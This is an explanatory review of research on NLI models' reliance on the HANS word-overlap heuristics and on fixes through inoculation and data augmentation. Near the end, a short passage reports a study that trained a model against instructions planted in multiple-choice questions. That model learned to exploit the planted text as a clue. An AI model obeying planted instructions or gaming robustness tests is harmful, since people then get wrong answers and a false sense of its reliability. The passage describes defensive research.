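# Inoculation by fine-tuning and syntactic augmentation against the HANS heuristics

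## The three heuristics, the HANS test set, and two explanations of failure

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. For example, "The lawyer saw the actor" entails "The lawyer saw someone" but not "The actor saw the lawyer". Researchers use the task to test how well language models handle the meaning of sentences, and by 2018 the best models did well on the standard tests. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) then introduced a test set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) and showed that several of these models behaved as if they relied on a shortcut. They nearly always answered "entailment" when the hypothesis used only words from the premise, in any order.

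Researchers have since tried several remedies, including inoculation by fine-tuning and syntactic augmentation. Inoculation trains a finished model a little further on a small sample of the examples it fails. Augmentation adds sentences altered by a grammatical rule, such as swapping subject and object, to the original training set. A few hundred examples can remove much of a model's reliance on the heuristics. It is harder to say why so few are enough, or whether the improvement extends to kinds of sentences that the added examples did not contain. The answers depend on exactly what HANS measures.

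### The task and its main training set

In the usual version of the task, a model chooses one of three labels. The right label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is, *contradiction* if it must be false whenever the premise is true, and *neutral* otherwise.

Most of the models discussed here learned the task from MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes the corpus, which has 433,000 sentence pairs, 392,702 of them in the training set. The premises come from ten kinds of American English, including government reports, telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. Paid online crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses. Each worker read a premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely correct given the premise, one that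 might be correct, and one definitely incorrect.

The procedure probably encouraged workers to reuse the premise's words, since this is an easy way to write something definitely correct. In one MNLI pair, the premise describes a controller who "received a third transmission from American 11", and the worker wrote an entailed hypothesis by dropping the time of day and changing "received" to "got". Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suggest that workers overused this strategy to save effort. Whatever the cause, counterexamples (training pairs with high word overlap whose correct label is not entailment) are very rare in MNLI, so treating overlap as proof of entailment causes very few errors in training.

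### BERT, pre-training and fine-tuning

Most of the experiments use BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google and trained in two stages. The difference between the stages matters for what follows.

Pre-training comes first and needs only unlabeled text. Devlin and colleagues used 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the words and word pieces at random, hid most of them, and trained the model to predict the originals from the text on both sides. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the source or came from somewhere else.

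Fine-tuning then continues training on labelled examples of one task. For NLI, the researcher joins the premise and hypothesis into one sequence with a separator between them. A new output layer turns the model's internal summary of that sequence into a score for each of the three labels. Training adjusts the new layer and all the existing parameters together, 110 million in the smaller version, BERT-base. Three passes through the training set are typical. Devlin and colleagues reported that BERT-base correctly labelled 84.6% of MNLI test pairs whose premises came from the same genres as the training data, and 83.4% of those whose premises came from other genres.

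BERT is exposed to a great deal of English grammar in pre-training, but it can learn how grammar affects entailment only from the fine-tuning data. If ignoring word order rarely causes errors on those data, the model could have good grammatical knowledge and not use it.

### Three shortcuts, one inside another

In this literature, a heuristic is a rule of thumb that gives the right label on most training examples but fails in general. McCoy and colleagues singled out three that depend on the surface form of the sentences. One refers to the parse tree, the diagram that divides a sentence into phrases and clauses.

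| Heuristic | Assumption | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | A premise entails any hypothesis made of its words | The judge was paid by the actor. → The actor paid the judge. | The actor was paid by the judge. → The actor paid the judge. |
| Subsequence | A premise entails any unbroken string of its words | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
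| Constituent | A premise entails any complete phrase or clause in its parse tree | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, which is a special case of lexical overlap. This is because a complete clause of the premise is always an unbroken string of its words, and any such string contains only words from the premise. The pairs in the last column, read from the bottom up, illustrate this. "The actor slept" is a whole clause of its premise, so all three heuristics give the wrong answer. "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken string but not a phrase or clause of its premise, because the subject of "danced" is the senator, so only the subsequence and overlap heuristics apply. "The actor paid the judge" uses words that are not next to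 each other in the premise, so only lexical overlap applies.

### How HANS was built

McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for words. One template for the subsequence heuristic has the premise "The *noun 1* *preposition* the *noun 2* *verb*" and the hypothesis "The *noun 2* *verb*". Filling the slots gives pairs such as "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran", where the premise never entails the hypothesis. For each heuristic they wrote five templates where its answer is correct and five where it is wrong, then generated 1,000 pairs from each. That makes 30 templates and 30,000 pairs, half of them entailed. Each template covers one subcase, which is a construction, such as the passive or the relative clause, with one correct label.

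The three heuristics are nested, but HANS keeps their groups of examples separate. No hypothesis in the lexical overlap group is an unbroken string of words from its premise, and none in the subsequence group is a complete phrase or clause of its premise. The score on each group therefore covers only pairs to which the narrower heuristics do not apply.

HANS has two controls that rule out other explanations for a model's answers. The first is for plausibility. "The student read the book" does not entail "The book read the student", but a model could get this right just by knowing that books do not read. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose words so that every noun makes sense as the subject of every verb and as the object of every transitive verb. The sentences describe judges, actors, doctors and senators seeing, visiting and helping each other, so a model cannot use plausibility to find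 the answer.

The other control concerns verbs. To see that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", a reader must know that "believed" can take a whole clause after it. Testing a model on this would be unfair if its training set only had "believed" with a noun as its object, so McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each of the relevant patterns.

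HANS has two labels, while MNLI has three. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into *non-entailment* because the distinction was often unclear for the HANS sentences. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may also have helped the judge, which suggests neutral. But someone who says the first usually implies that the second did not happen, which suggests contradiction. A model trained on MNLI still predicts one of three labels, and they count both neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. The merging does not cause the failures. When they merged the labels before training instead, BERT scored 0.04, 0.02 and 0.20 on the non-entailed overlap, subsequence and constituent pairs, no better overall than when they merged them afterwards.

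### What the models scored in 2019

McCoy and colleagues chose four models that process sentences differently. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) matches words in the premise to words in the hypothesis without any information about word order. ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence. SPINN receives a parse tree along with the words and uses it to combine phrases. BERT-base was the state of the art at the time. All four were trained on the MNLI training set. In the table, 1.00 means every answer was correct.

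| Model | MNLI test | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 0.72 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| ESIM | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| SPINN | 0.67 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| BERT | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

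BERT's accuracy was 0.84 on MNLI but only 0.16, 0.04 and 0.16 on the non-entailed HANS pairs for the three heuristics. These scores are far below the 0.50 expected from random guessing. Rather than guessing, BERT labelled most of these pairs "entailment", as the heuristics predict.

BERT's accuracy varied widely between constructions. It got 0.39 on non-entailed pairs with a conjunction, such as "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" with "The presidents saw the tourists", but 0.00 on subject–object swaps, which are about the simplest pairs in HANS. It correctly labelled a clause under "if" or "unless" as not entailed half the time, but never did so for the main clause of such a sentence, which is not entailed either. The nesting of the heuristics also didn't predict which group would be hardest, since BERT did better on constituent pairs than on subsequence pairs. McCoy and colleagues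 suggest that the particular subsequence constructions may be harder, or that a model may follow a broad heuristic but make exceptions for some narrower cases.

A single fine-tuning run is an unreliable basis for comparison. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training examples. The mean scores on non-entailed pairs were 0.28 for lexical overlap, 0.05 for subsequence and 0.13 for constituent, while the score on MNLI was again 0.84. From here on, the baseline is these three means rather than the single run in the table.

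These findings are from 2019 and concern a model that is now small and old, but the same training procedure still gives much the same result. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI in three runs and got average scores of 0.10, 0.01 and 0.05 on the three non-entailed groups. RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT with a revised pre-training procedure, scored 0.81, 0.30 and 0.41 with the same fine-tuning data. The improvement was large on lexical overlap and smaller on the other two groups.

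### How people do on the same pairs

Models' failures on HANS would mean little if people failed it too, so McCoy and colleagues gave a subset of it to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and to three linguists who were unfamiliar with the project. The crowdworkers were right 76% of the time and the linguists 97%.

The crowdworkers' 76% accuracy comes from the more attentive half of those recruited. Each person also answered ten very easy control questions, and McCoy and colleagues excluded the 105 people who missed even one, leaving 95. Even so, 76% is well below the 92% that an earlier study found for the same population on MNLI, so HANS is harder for people as well as for models.

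Crowdworkers' errors were spread almost evenly, with 75% accuracy on entailed pairs and 77% on non-entailed pairs. A person who followed the overlap heuristic would score near 100% on the entailed pairs and near zero on the others, as the models did. The heuristics are therefore unlikely to have driven the human errors. People may still be misled on some constructions. Psycholinguists have found that after reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people answer that Jerry did play the violin, and HANS contains sentences of that type. Evidently, such errors were either too rare to make the two scores differ much or were offset by other errors.

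### Balanced accuracy

Since a model can do well on one half of HANS by failing the other, a single figure has to take in both halves. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

balanced accuracy = (accuracy on entailed pairs + accuracy on non-entailed pairs) / 2

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 1.00 on the entailed pairs and 0.00 on the non-entailed pairs, so its balanced accuracy is (1.00 + 0.00) / 2 = 0.50. A model that always answers "non-entailment" has the reverse scores and the same balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy therefore helps distinguish a real improvement from a switch to always answering "non-entailment", which would raise the first model's score on the non-entailed pairs to 1.00 but leave its balanced accuracy at 0.50. On the full HANS set, balanced accuracy equals ordinary accuracy because there are as many entailed pairs as non-entailed ones.

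By this measure, DA and ESIM scored 0.50 in 2019, SPINN 0.51 and BERT 0.55. The 100 later BERT runs averaged 0.57. All of these scores are close to what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

The mean of the two accuracies can still hide a bias towards "entailment", so it needs to be read alongside them. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 70 times as many parameters as BERT-base, on a small part of MNLI. The model got 99.9% of entailed and 39.2% of non-entailed HANS pairs right, for a balanced accuracy of about 0.70. A model that scored 0.70 on each half would have the same balanced accuracy but no bias towards "entailment".

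### Data gap or model limit

Scores like BERT's have two possible explanations. One is a **data gap**, where the model fails because its training data did not show what the task requires. The other is a **model limit**, where the model cannot represent or learn what the task requires. In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) drew this distinction, as "dataset weakness" and "model weakness", for challenge datasets in general, meaning test sets built to expose failures in models that do well on the standard test. Better data would fix a data gap, while a model limit calls for a different model.

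Min and colleagues propose two more specific explanations for BERT's failures on HANS. The Missed Connection Hypothesis is that BERT extracts the relevant grammatical information from a sentence but does not use it for inference, because too few MNLI examples show that it should. The Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis is that BERT did not learn this information in pre-training. This second hypothesis is weaker than the claim that the model cannot represent the information, because a pre-trained BERT might lack some piece of grammar and still be able to learn it from enough examples.

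Both explanations can be true at once, as Liu et al. and Min et al. point out. The simplest way is for them to apply to different constructions. BERT might represent subjects and objects well enough but never have needed that information for MNLI, and it might represent passives poorly.

The two explanations can also hold for the same sentence. "The doctors visited the lawyer" entails itself but not "The lawyer visited the doctors." DA has no access to word order, so it must give both hypotheses the same label, whatever data it is trained on. But even if DA could represent word order, training on MNLI would have done little to teach it to use it.

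What counts as a gap in the training data also depends partly on the model. McCoy and colleagues note that SPINN did better than DA and ESIM on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs after training on the same corpus. They infer that MNLI contains some evidence against the heuristics, which a model with parse trees can use and the others cannot. This inference is reasonable but thinly supported. SPINN scored 0.10 higher than ESIM on non-entailed constituent pairs but 0.06 lower on entailed ones, so more than half of its advantage could come from being slightly less likely to answer "entailment" for any pair. McCoy and colleagues attribute most of the models' failure to the training set.

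HANS scores alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict failure. The explanations differ in what they predict when the training data change. Min and colleagues argue that if BERT already has the grammar and only fails to connect it to the inference task, a small number of examples of one construction should be enough, and the improvement should extend to constructions absent from those examples. If BERT lacks the grammar itself, it will need more examples, covering each construction separately, and training on one construction will help little with the others.

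## Fine-tuning on a small sample of the challenge data

The most direct way to change the training data is to add some of the examples the model fails on. Liu and colleagues used this to find out why a challenge dataset is hard. They fine-tune the model on a small sample of the challenge data, which they compare to exposing a patient to a small dose of a pathogen. If the model can then handle the rest of the challenge data, better training data would probably have prevented the failure. They tested the method on six challenge datasets and four models, but these did not include HANS or BERT, so applying their conclusions to BERT's failures on HANS requires further evidence.

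### The procedure

The method needs an original dataset, such as MNLI, with a training set, a test set and a development set (held-out examples for deciding when to stop training). It also needs a challenge dataset with a small training portion and a test portion. The steps are:

1. Train the model on the original training set.
2. Test it on both the original and the challenge test sets. The difference between the two scores is the performance gap.
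3. Draw a small sample from the challenge training portion and continue training the model on that sample alone.
4. Stop when the score on the original development set has not improved for five epochs, or passes through the sample.
5. Test the model on both test sets again.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with samples of different sizes, up to 1,000 examples.

The samples are nested, so the sample of 100 examples includes the 5 from the smaller sample, and the sample of 1,000 includes all 100.

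Step 4 uses the original development set, so deciding when to stop requires no extra challenge data. This also guards against forgetting the original task, which nothing else in the later training does, because the sample in step 3 contains no original examples. But the rule may stop training too early. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI and found that its MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three epochs, while its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth.

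According to the appendix, Liu and colleagues tried several learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. For each sample size, they reported the best challenge score from any of these rates. This makes recovery look somewhat easier than it is, because someone who didn't already have the challenge results could not choose the rate this way. It also makes the failures to recover more convincing, since they happened even with the most favourable rate.

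### How much of the gap closes

Liu and colleagues report recovery as a share of the performance gap:

share of gap closed = (challenge score after − challenge score before) / (original score before − challenge score before)

"Before" and "after" refer to the fine-tuning on challenge data. An example comes from question answering, where a model has to find the answer to a question in a passage. Chen and Tanrikulu (2024), in *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation*, trained a small model on SQuAD, a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. It scored 86.32 on SQuAD and 71.02 on Adversarial SQuAD, where many passages end with an added sentence meant to mislead. The scores are F1 scores, which measure how closely the words of the model's answer match those of the correct one. After fine-tuning on 700 adversarial examples, the model scored 81.33 on the adversarial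 set:

(81.33 − 71.02) / (86.32 − 71.02) = 10.31 / 15.30 = 0.67

Fine-tuning closed 67% of the gap but lowered the SQuAD score to 84.24. The two scores then differed by only 2.91. Measured by that difference, 81% of the gap would have closed, but part of that is the model getting worse at the original task. The formula therefore uses the original score from before fine-tuning, so any drop in that score has to be checked separately.

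### Three outcomes

Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes by what happens to the two scores.

- **The gap closes and the original score holds.** They take this to mean that the original training data lacked diversity and that the challenge dataset has not revealed a weakness in the model family.
- **Neither score changes.** They read this as a fundamental weakness of the model, which cannot adapt to the challenge data even after seeing some of it.
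- **The original score falls**, whether or not the challenge score rises. Here the challenge data somehow conflict with the original data. The labels may occur in different proportions, for example, or a cue may predict the label in one dataset and not in the other.

Results can also fall between these cases, and Liu and colleagues say that those need deeper analysis.

### Results on the NLI stress tests

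Five of the six challenge datasets were NLI "stress tests" that Naik and colleagues built in 2018, mostly by altering MNLI pairs. Liu and colleagues applied the method to ESIM and DA after training both on MNLI.

| Stress test | What is different | Result of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" at the end of the hypothesis | Both models recover quickly and keep their MNLI accuracy |
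| Negation | "and false is not true" at the end of the hypothesis | Both models recover quickly and keep their MNLI accuracy |
| Spelling errors | A misspelled word, such as "ordets" for "orders" | Little recovery, no loss on MNLI |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" five times at the end of the premise | Little recovery, no loss on MNLI |
| Numerical reasoning | New pairs about quantities | Full recovery, substantial loss on MNLI |

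On the word overlap and negation tests, ESIM closed over 90% of the gap with only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of the MNLI training set. This is not very surprising, because the added phrases are always true and never change the correct label, so the model only has to learn to ignore them.

The failure to recover on the spelling test is better evidence of a model limit than the failure on the length mismatch test. ESIM's length mismatch score was only 2.5% below its MNLI score before fine-tuning, so there was little to recover. On the spelling test, Liu and colleagues also trained a version of ESIM that reads words letter by letter, and it did no better, which suggests that the problem goes beyond how the model represents single words. But misspellings take many forms, and a model that does not recover with 1,000 examples might recover with 100,000.

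The numerical reasoning test looked like a success at first. ESIM closed the whole gap with 100 examples and DA with 750. Liu and colleagues doubted that a model could learn to reason about quantities from so few examples, so they looked for an easier way to get the answers right. Three rules, applied in order, were enough for most of the 7,596 pairs:

1. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", answer "contradiction". This covers 1,235 pairs and is right every time.
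2. If the hypothesis contains one of those phrases, answer "neutral". This covers 2,664 pairs and is right for 2,532 of them, which are all the neutral pairs in the dataset.
3. Otherwise, answer "entailment". This covers the remaining 3,697 pairs and is right for 2,466.

Together the rules label 6,233 pairs (82%) correctly without any arithmetic, compared with 33% for always giving the same answer. The models may well have learned something like these rules. That would also explain the loss on MNLI, where "more than" in a hypothesis is no reason to answer "neutral".

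### What "word overlap" means here

The word overlap stress test and HANS are close to opposites, so the word overlap result does not show that the failures on HANS are also due to a gap in the training data. Every word of a HANS hypothesis comes from the premise. In the stress test, "and true is true" adds words to the hypothesis that the premise usually does not contain, which lowers the overlap. A model that relies on overlap will then predict "entailment" too rarely, whereas on HANS it does so too often. The fix also differs, because on HANS the model cannot safely ignore any part of the hypothesis and has to work out who did what to whom.

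DA shows how much the tests differ. It recovered quickly on the stress test, even though it cannot tell a sentence from the same sentence with subject and object swapped.

### Adversarial SQuAD and the position of the misleading sentence

For the sixth dataset, Adversarial SQuAD, Liu and colleagues used BiDAF and QANet, two question-answering models from before BERT. Fine-tuning BiDAF on 400 adversarial examples closed more than 60% of the gap but lowered its performance on SQuAD by 7%, and QANet showed the same trend. Liu and colleagues suspected that the models were using another shortcut, because the misleading sentence always comes last and a model can avoid it by ignoring the end of the passage.

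Chen and Tanrikulu shuffled the sentences of each adversarial passage so that the position of the misleading sentence was no longer a clue. Fine-tuning on 700 randomly chosen examples had raised their model's score by 10.31 points when that sentence came last. On the shuffled passages, the gain was less than half as large, at 4.88 points (from 69.05 to 73.93).

Chen and Tanrikulu also tried selecting the examples by how much the model's score on each one varied. They trained the model on the adversarial set for five epochs, then used the 500 most variable examples for the inoculation. This gave larger gains, 12.36 points on the ordinary adversarial passages and 6.98 on the shuffled ones. The drop of almost half after shuffling suggests that the benefit depends partly on where the misleading sentence stands, although Chen and Tanrikulu conclude that it does not. The improvement did not extend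 to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions from other sources, where the score fell from 49.84 to 46.90. The gains on the adversarial passages may also be too high, because Chen and Tanrikulu describe no separate test portion and the model may have trained on some of the test passages.

### Learning curves on HANS and PAWS

Tu and colleagues ran a more direct test on HANS, training BERT and RoBERTa models on increasing amounts of HANS data and plotting the accuracy for each amount. For comparison, they did the same with PAWS, a challenge dataset for recognising paraphrases. Its sentence pairs have nearly the same words but often different meanings, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" They used up to 11,990 training examples from each dataset and tested on the rest.

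All the models quickly reached 100% on HANS. On PAWS they improved slowly and struggled to reach about 90% even with all 11,990 examples.

This probably wasn't inoculation as described in the six steps above. Tu and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues for the approach, but they say they fine-tuned pre-trained models on the challenge datasets "directly" and mention no earlier training on MNLI. If there was none, the models had no MNLI accuracy to lose and no overlap heuristic from MNLI to unlearn. In that case, the curves show that a pre-trained BERT can learn to label HANS pairs from HANS examples, but not how many examples a BERT already trained on MNLI would need or how well it would still do on MNLI afterwards.

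Even so, the result counts against the strongest version of the model-limit explanation, because BERT can evidently represent what it needs to label new pairs from the HANS templates. The result does not rule out the weaker Representational Inadequacy Hypothesis, since BERT may have learned the missing grammar from the HANS examples.

HANS has 30 templates, each with a single correct label, and a random sample of 11,990 pairs contains about 400 from each. A model could therefore label every pair correctly by learning to recognise 30 patterns. This takes more than the three rules for the numbers test, because the model has to notice which noun stands where, but much less than a general grasp of how grammar affects entailment. Later experiments on other constructions confirm that passing the usual test after inoculation doesn't guarantee such a grasp, since a model can pass it and still fail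 when the test examples differ more from the training examples.

Tu and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to the variety and complexity of the sentences. Unlike HANS, PAWS does not come from a handful of templates. Its sentences are also longer, averaging 20.7 words to HANS's 9.2, and their parse trees are higher, averaging 11.4 levels to HANS's 7.5. Within PAWS, BERT-base and RoBERTa-base did worse on longer sentences and on those with higher trees. Length and complexity therefore seem to matter, but comparing the two datasets cannot separate their effect from that of the templates. Short sentences as varied as those in PAWS might also take many examples to learn.

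They conclude more broadly that different patterns need different numbers of examples. This fits another of their findings, that BERT's accuracy on HANS drops when its training data leaves out the few counterexamples in MNLI.

### From quick recovery to a data gap

Liu and colleagues state the inference from quick recovery to a data gap in a sentence or two. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

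1. The model does well on the original test set and much worse on the challenge test set.
2. After training on a few challenge examples, it does nearly as well on new challenge examples as on the original test set, and its original score holds.
3. The fine-tuning changed only the values of the model's parameters, so a model of this kind can represent whatever the new challenge examples require.
4. A few examples are not enough to teach a model a difficult skill that it lacks entirely.
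5. So the model failed mainly because its original training data had too few examples of this sort.

The first two premises are observations, and the third follows from the second. The argument depends mostly on the fourth, which Liu and colleagues rely on when they doubt that 50 examples could teach a model numerical reasoning. But the numbers test shows that the conclusion doesn't follow from premise 4 alone. If a few examples cannot teach a difficult skill, the model may have had most of the skill already, or the challenge test may not require it. Only the first possibility supports a data gap in the relevant sense.

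Liu and colleagues concede that when a model recovers easily but loses accuracy on the original data, the challenge dataset probably tests one narrow aspect of a phenomenon and not its full breadth. That loss is a useful warning sign, but a model can also learn a shortcut without it, because a shortcut lowers the original score only if it gives wrong answers on the original data. A model that learned to skip the words "and true is true" would lose no accuracy on MNLI, where they hardly ever occur. Similarly, a model might learn the 30 HANS templates without changing its answers to ordinary MNLI pairs.

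Recovery on a stress test may mean little, as negation shows. ESIM and DA needed few examples to overcome the negation stress test, but the test only required a model to disregard one fixed phrase. Negation is still hard for much stronger models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked recent language models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" and found that in 37–71% of cases the models gave the same answer as they did to the question without "not".

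Liu and colleagues also assume that the labels in the challenge sample are fairly balanced. Otherwise the model can learn to always give the most common label. They left out a sixth stress test, on antonyms, because every pair in it is a contradiction. A model that always answered "contradiction" would score 100% on it but do badly on MNLI. A random sample of HANS avoids this problem because half the pairs in HANS are entailed. If the sample contained only non-entailed pairs, the model could learn to always answer "non-entailment", so the result would need checking with balanced accuracy.

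Failure to recover is even weaker evidence of a limit in the model, because the result depends on how many examples the researchers tried. On PAWS, someone who stopped after a few hundred examples might have concluded that BERT could not learn the task, although it reached about 90% with more.

### Inference from tables

Gupta, Bhat and colleagues (2021), in *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?*, later applied the method to a version of NLI in which the premise is a table, such as the box of facts at the top of a Wikipedia article. They started from RoBERTa-large trained on pairs of tables and hypotheses. They altered some hypotheses, for instance by changing a number or a name, and fine-tuned the model on 100 to 300 of the altered pairs. Where the alteration changed the correct label, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 57.9% with 100 examples, and more examples did not help. Accuracy on the main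 original test set fell from 74.9% to 67.4%. They concluded that the model relied on accidental patterns in each dataset and could not do well on both.

Label imbalance probably explains much of that loss. None of the altered pairs were neutral, but some pairs in the original test set were. On a sample of non-neutral original pairs, accuracy fell only from 68.9% to 68.1%, so the model may mainly have become less likely to answer "neutral". In a second experiment, the researchers changed the facts in the tables, and accuracy on non-neutral original pairs fell from 72.0% to 66.1%, a loss that is harder to attribute to label imbalance.

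Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, also used RoBERTa-large and the same table data, with 500 examples for each of five kinds of change to the hypothesis. The shares in this table come from applying the formula above to their scores. The original test set is their main one, on which the model scored 72.7% before fine-tuning.

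| Kind of change | Challenge accuracy before | Challenge accuracy after | Share of gap closed | Original accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 46.9% | 71.9% | 97% | 66.9% |
| Misspelling | 57.3% | 59.2% | 12% | 75.3% |
| Paraphrase | 67.1% | 66.8% | −5% | 73.6% |
| Numbers | 67.2% | 85.4% | 330% | 62.1% |
| Places | 70.2% | 86.1% | 631% | 55.8% |

A much stronger model thus showed a pattern similar to that of ESIM and DA. It recovered on negation, barely improved on misspellings, and improved on numbers but lost accuracy on the original task. The figures above 100% mean that the fine-tuned model did far better on the challenge pairs than it had ever done on the original ones. The gaps for numbers and places were small before fine-tuning, which inflates the percentages, but accuracies of 85% and 86% are still suspicious. Better reasoning about numbers should only bring a model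 up to its usual level, so a jump well past it suggests that something about how the researchers made the pairs reveals the answer.

Accuracy on the original data fell less when the model trained on all five kinds of challenge examples together. With 500 examples of each kind, accuracy on the main original test set stayed at 72.6%, while accuracy still reached 82.0% on the number examples and 66.1% on the negation examples. A drop after training on one kind of example therefore doesn't prove that the challenge data and the original data conflict, since training on a narrow sample may be enough to cause it.

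### Language models since GPT-3.5

Gupta, Pandya and colleagues also adapted the method for large language models by putting the examples in the prompt, without changing the model's parameters. GPT-3.5 averaged 57.6% on the altered pairs with no examples. With a description of misspellings and some worked examples, including misspelled ones, it averaged 67.1% and improved on all five kinds of change. Worked examples of ordinary pairs alone raised the average to 64.2%, so about two thirds of the improvement came without any challenge examples. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on a mixture of altered pairs, which helped GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B but not the smaller Flan-T5-Large.

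Examples in the prompt can also fail to correct most of a model's weakness. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) describes tests of leading language models on elementary-school problems with small changes that alter the answer. Including a few changed problems in the prompt as examples helped, but the models still did over 30% worse than on the original versions.

More recent studies mostly fine-tune language models on altered examples without calling it inoculation. (*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a different method, in which a model is prompted to show an unwanted trait during training so that it shows the trait less afterwards.) *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) measured how much of their score programming models lost when the inputs were altered. The average loss was 78.2% before fine-tuning, 12.8% after fine-tuning on ordinary examples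 and 8.2% after fine-tuning on altered ones. Without the ordinary examples as a control, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the altered ones. The risk of this mistake is smaller in the original method, where the model has already trained on the original task in step 1, but it is considerable for a general language model without that training.

Altered examples make a large difference in some cases. *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026) studies models that check claims containing numbers against evidence. Its explanation is that ordinary training data contains no claims that look plausible but have the wrong number. After fine-tuning on altered claims, a model with 0.6 billion parameters beat GPT-5.4 Pro, which had no such fine-tuning, by at least 14 percentage points on true claims that the researchers had made false. The benefit extended to other languages,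 but accuracy did not improve on a different fact-checking dataset.

*Zuse* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports the same kind of shortcut that Liu and colleagues found in the numbers test. The developers wanted to stop a 4-billion-parameter model from obeying instructions planted in the text of multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned it on examples with planted instructions, and the share of cases in which it followed them fell from 37.6% to 0.2%. But its accuracy was now higher with the planted instructions than without them, 81.7% against 75.6%. Every planted instruction in the training examples had recommended a wrong option, so the model could use them to rule options out. When the developers let some recommend the right option, accuracy with planted instructions fell to 71.9%, against 75.5% without them. They advise checking whether accuracy improves under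 attack, which is the same warning sign as a gap that closes by more than 100%.

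## Training on some constructions and testing on others

A model could pass HANS just by recognising its 30 templates, so a stricter test leaves some constructions out of the added training examples. It then measures carry-over, which is the improvement on the constructions left out. McCoy and colleagues ran both the ordinary test and the stricter one in 2019, and other researchers have run similar tests on other kinds of inference. Carry-over was strong between some constructions and absent between others.

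### Adding all 30 constructions

McCoy and colleagues used the HANS templates to generate 30,000 pairs that do not appear in HANS. They added these pairs to the MNLI training set, making it about 8% larger, and trained all four of their models on the combined data. This method mixes challenge examples with MNLI examples from the start of training, whereas inoculation takes a model that has already been trained and trains it further on challenge examples alone.

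| Model | MNLI test, before and after | Non-entailed: overlap | Non-entailed: subsequence | Non-entailed: constituent | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72.4%, 66.0% | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| ESIM | 77.3%, 77.6% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SPINN | 67.0%, 63.9% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
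| BERT | 84.1%, 84.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

BERT and ESIM made almost no errors on HANS after this training, and their MNLI accuracy did not fall. An inability to represent what the HANS pairs require therefore cannot explain why these two models originally failed.

Mixing the new examples with the original training data can protect performance on the original task. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, compared mixing with further training on InferSent, a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers and then compares the lists. They first trained it on SNLI, an older NLI corpus of about 550,000 pairs based on image captions. Further training on 40,000 pairs of comparative sentences alone raised its accuracy on new comparatives from 45% to 99.8% but lowered its SNLI accuracy from 84.8% to 56.4%. When they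 mixed the same 40,000 pairs with SNLI and trained from scratch, the model got over 99% on the comparatives and 85.0% on SNLI. The loss therefore came from the order of training, not from a conflict between the datasets.

### Why the bag-of-words model still fails

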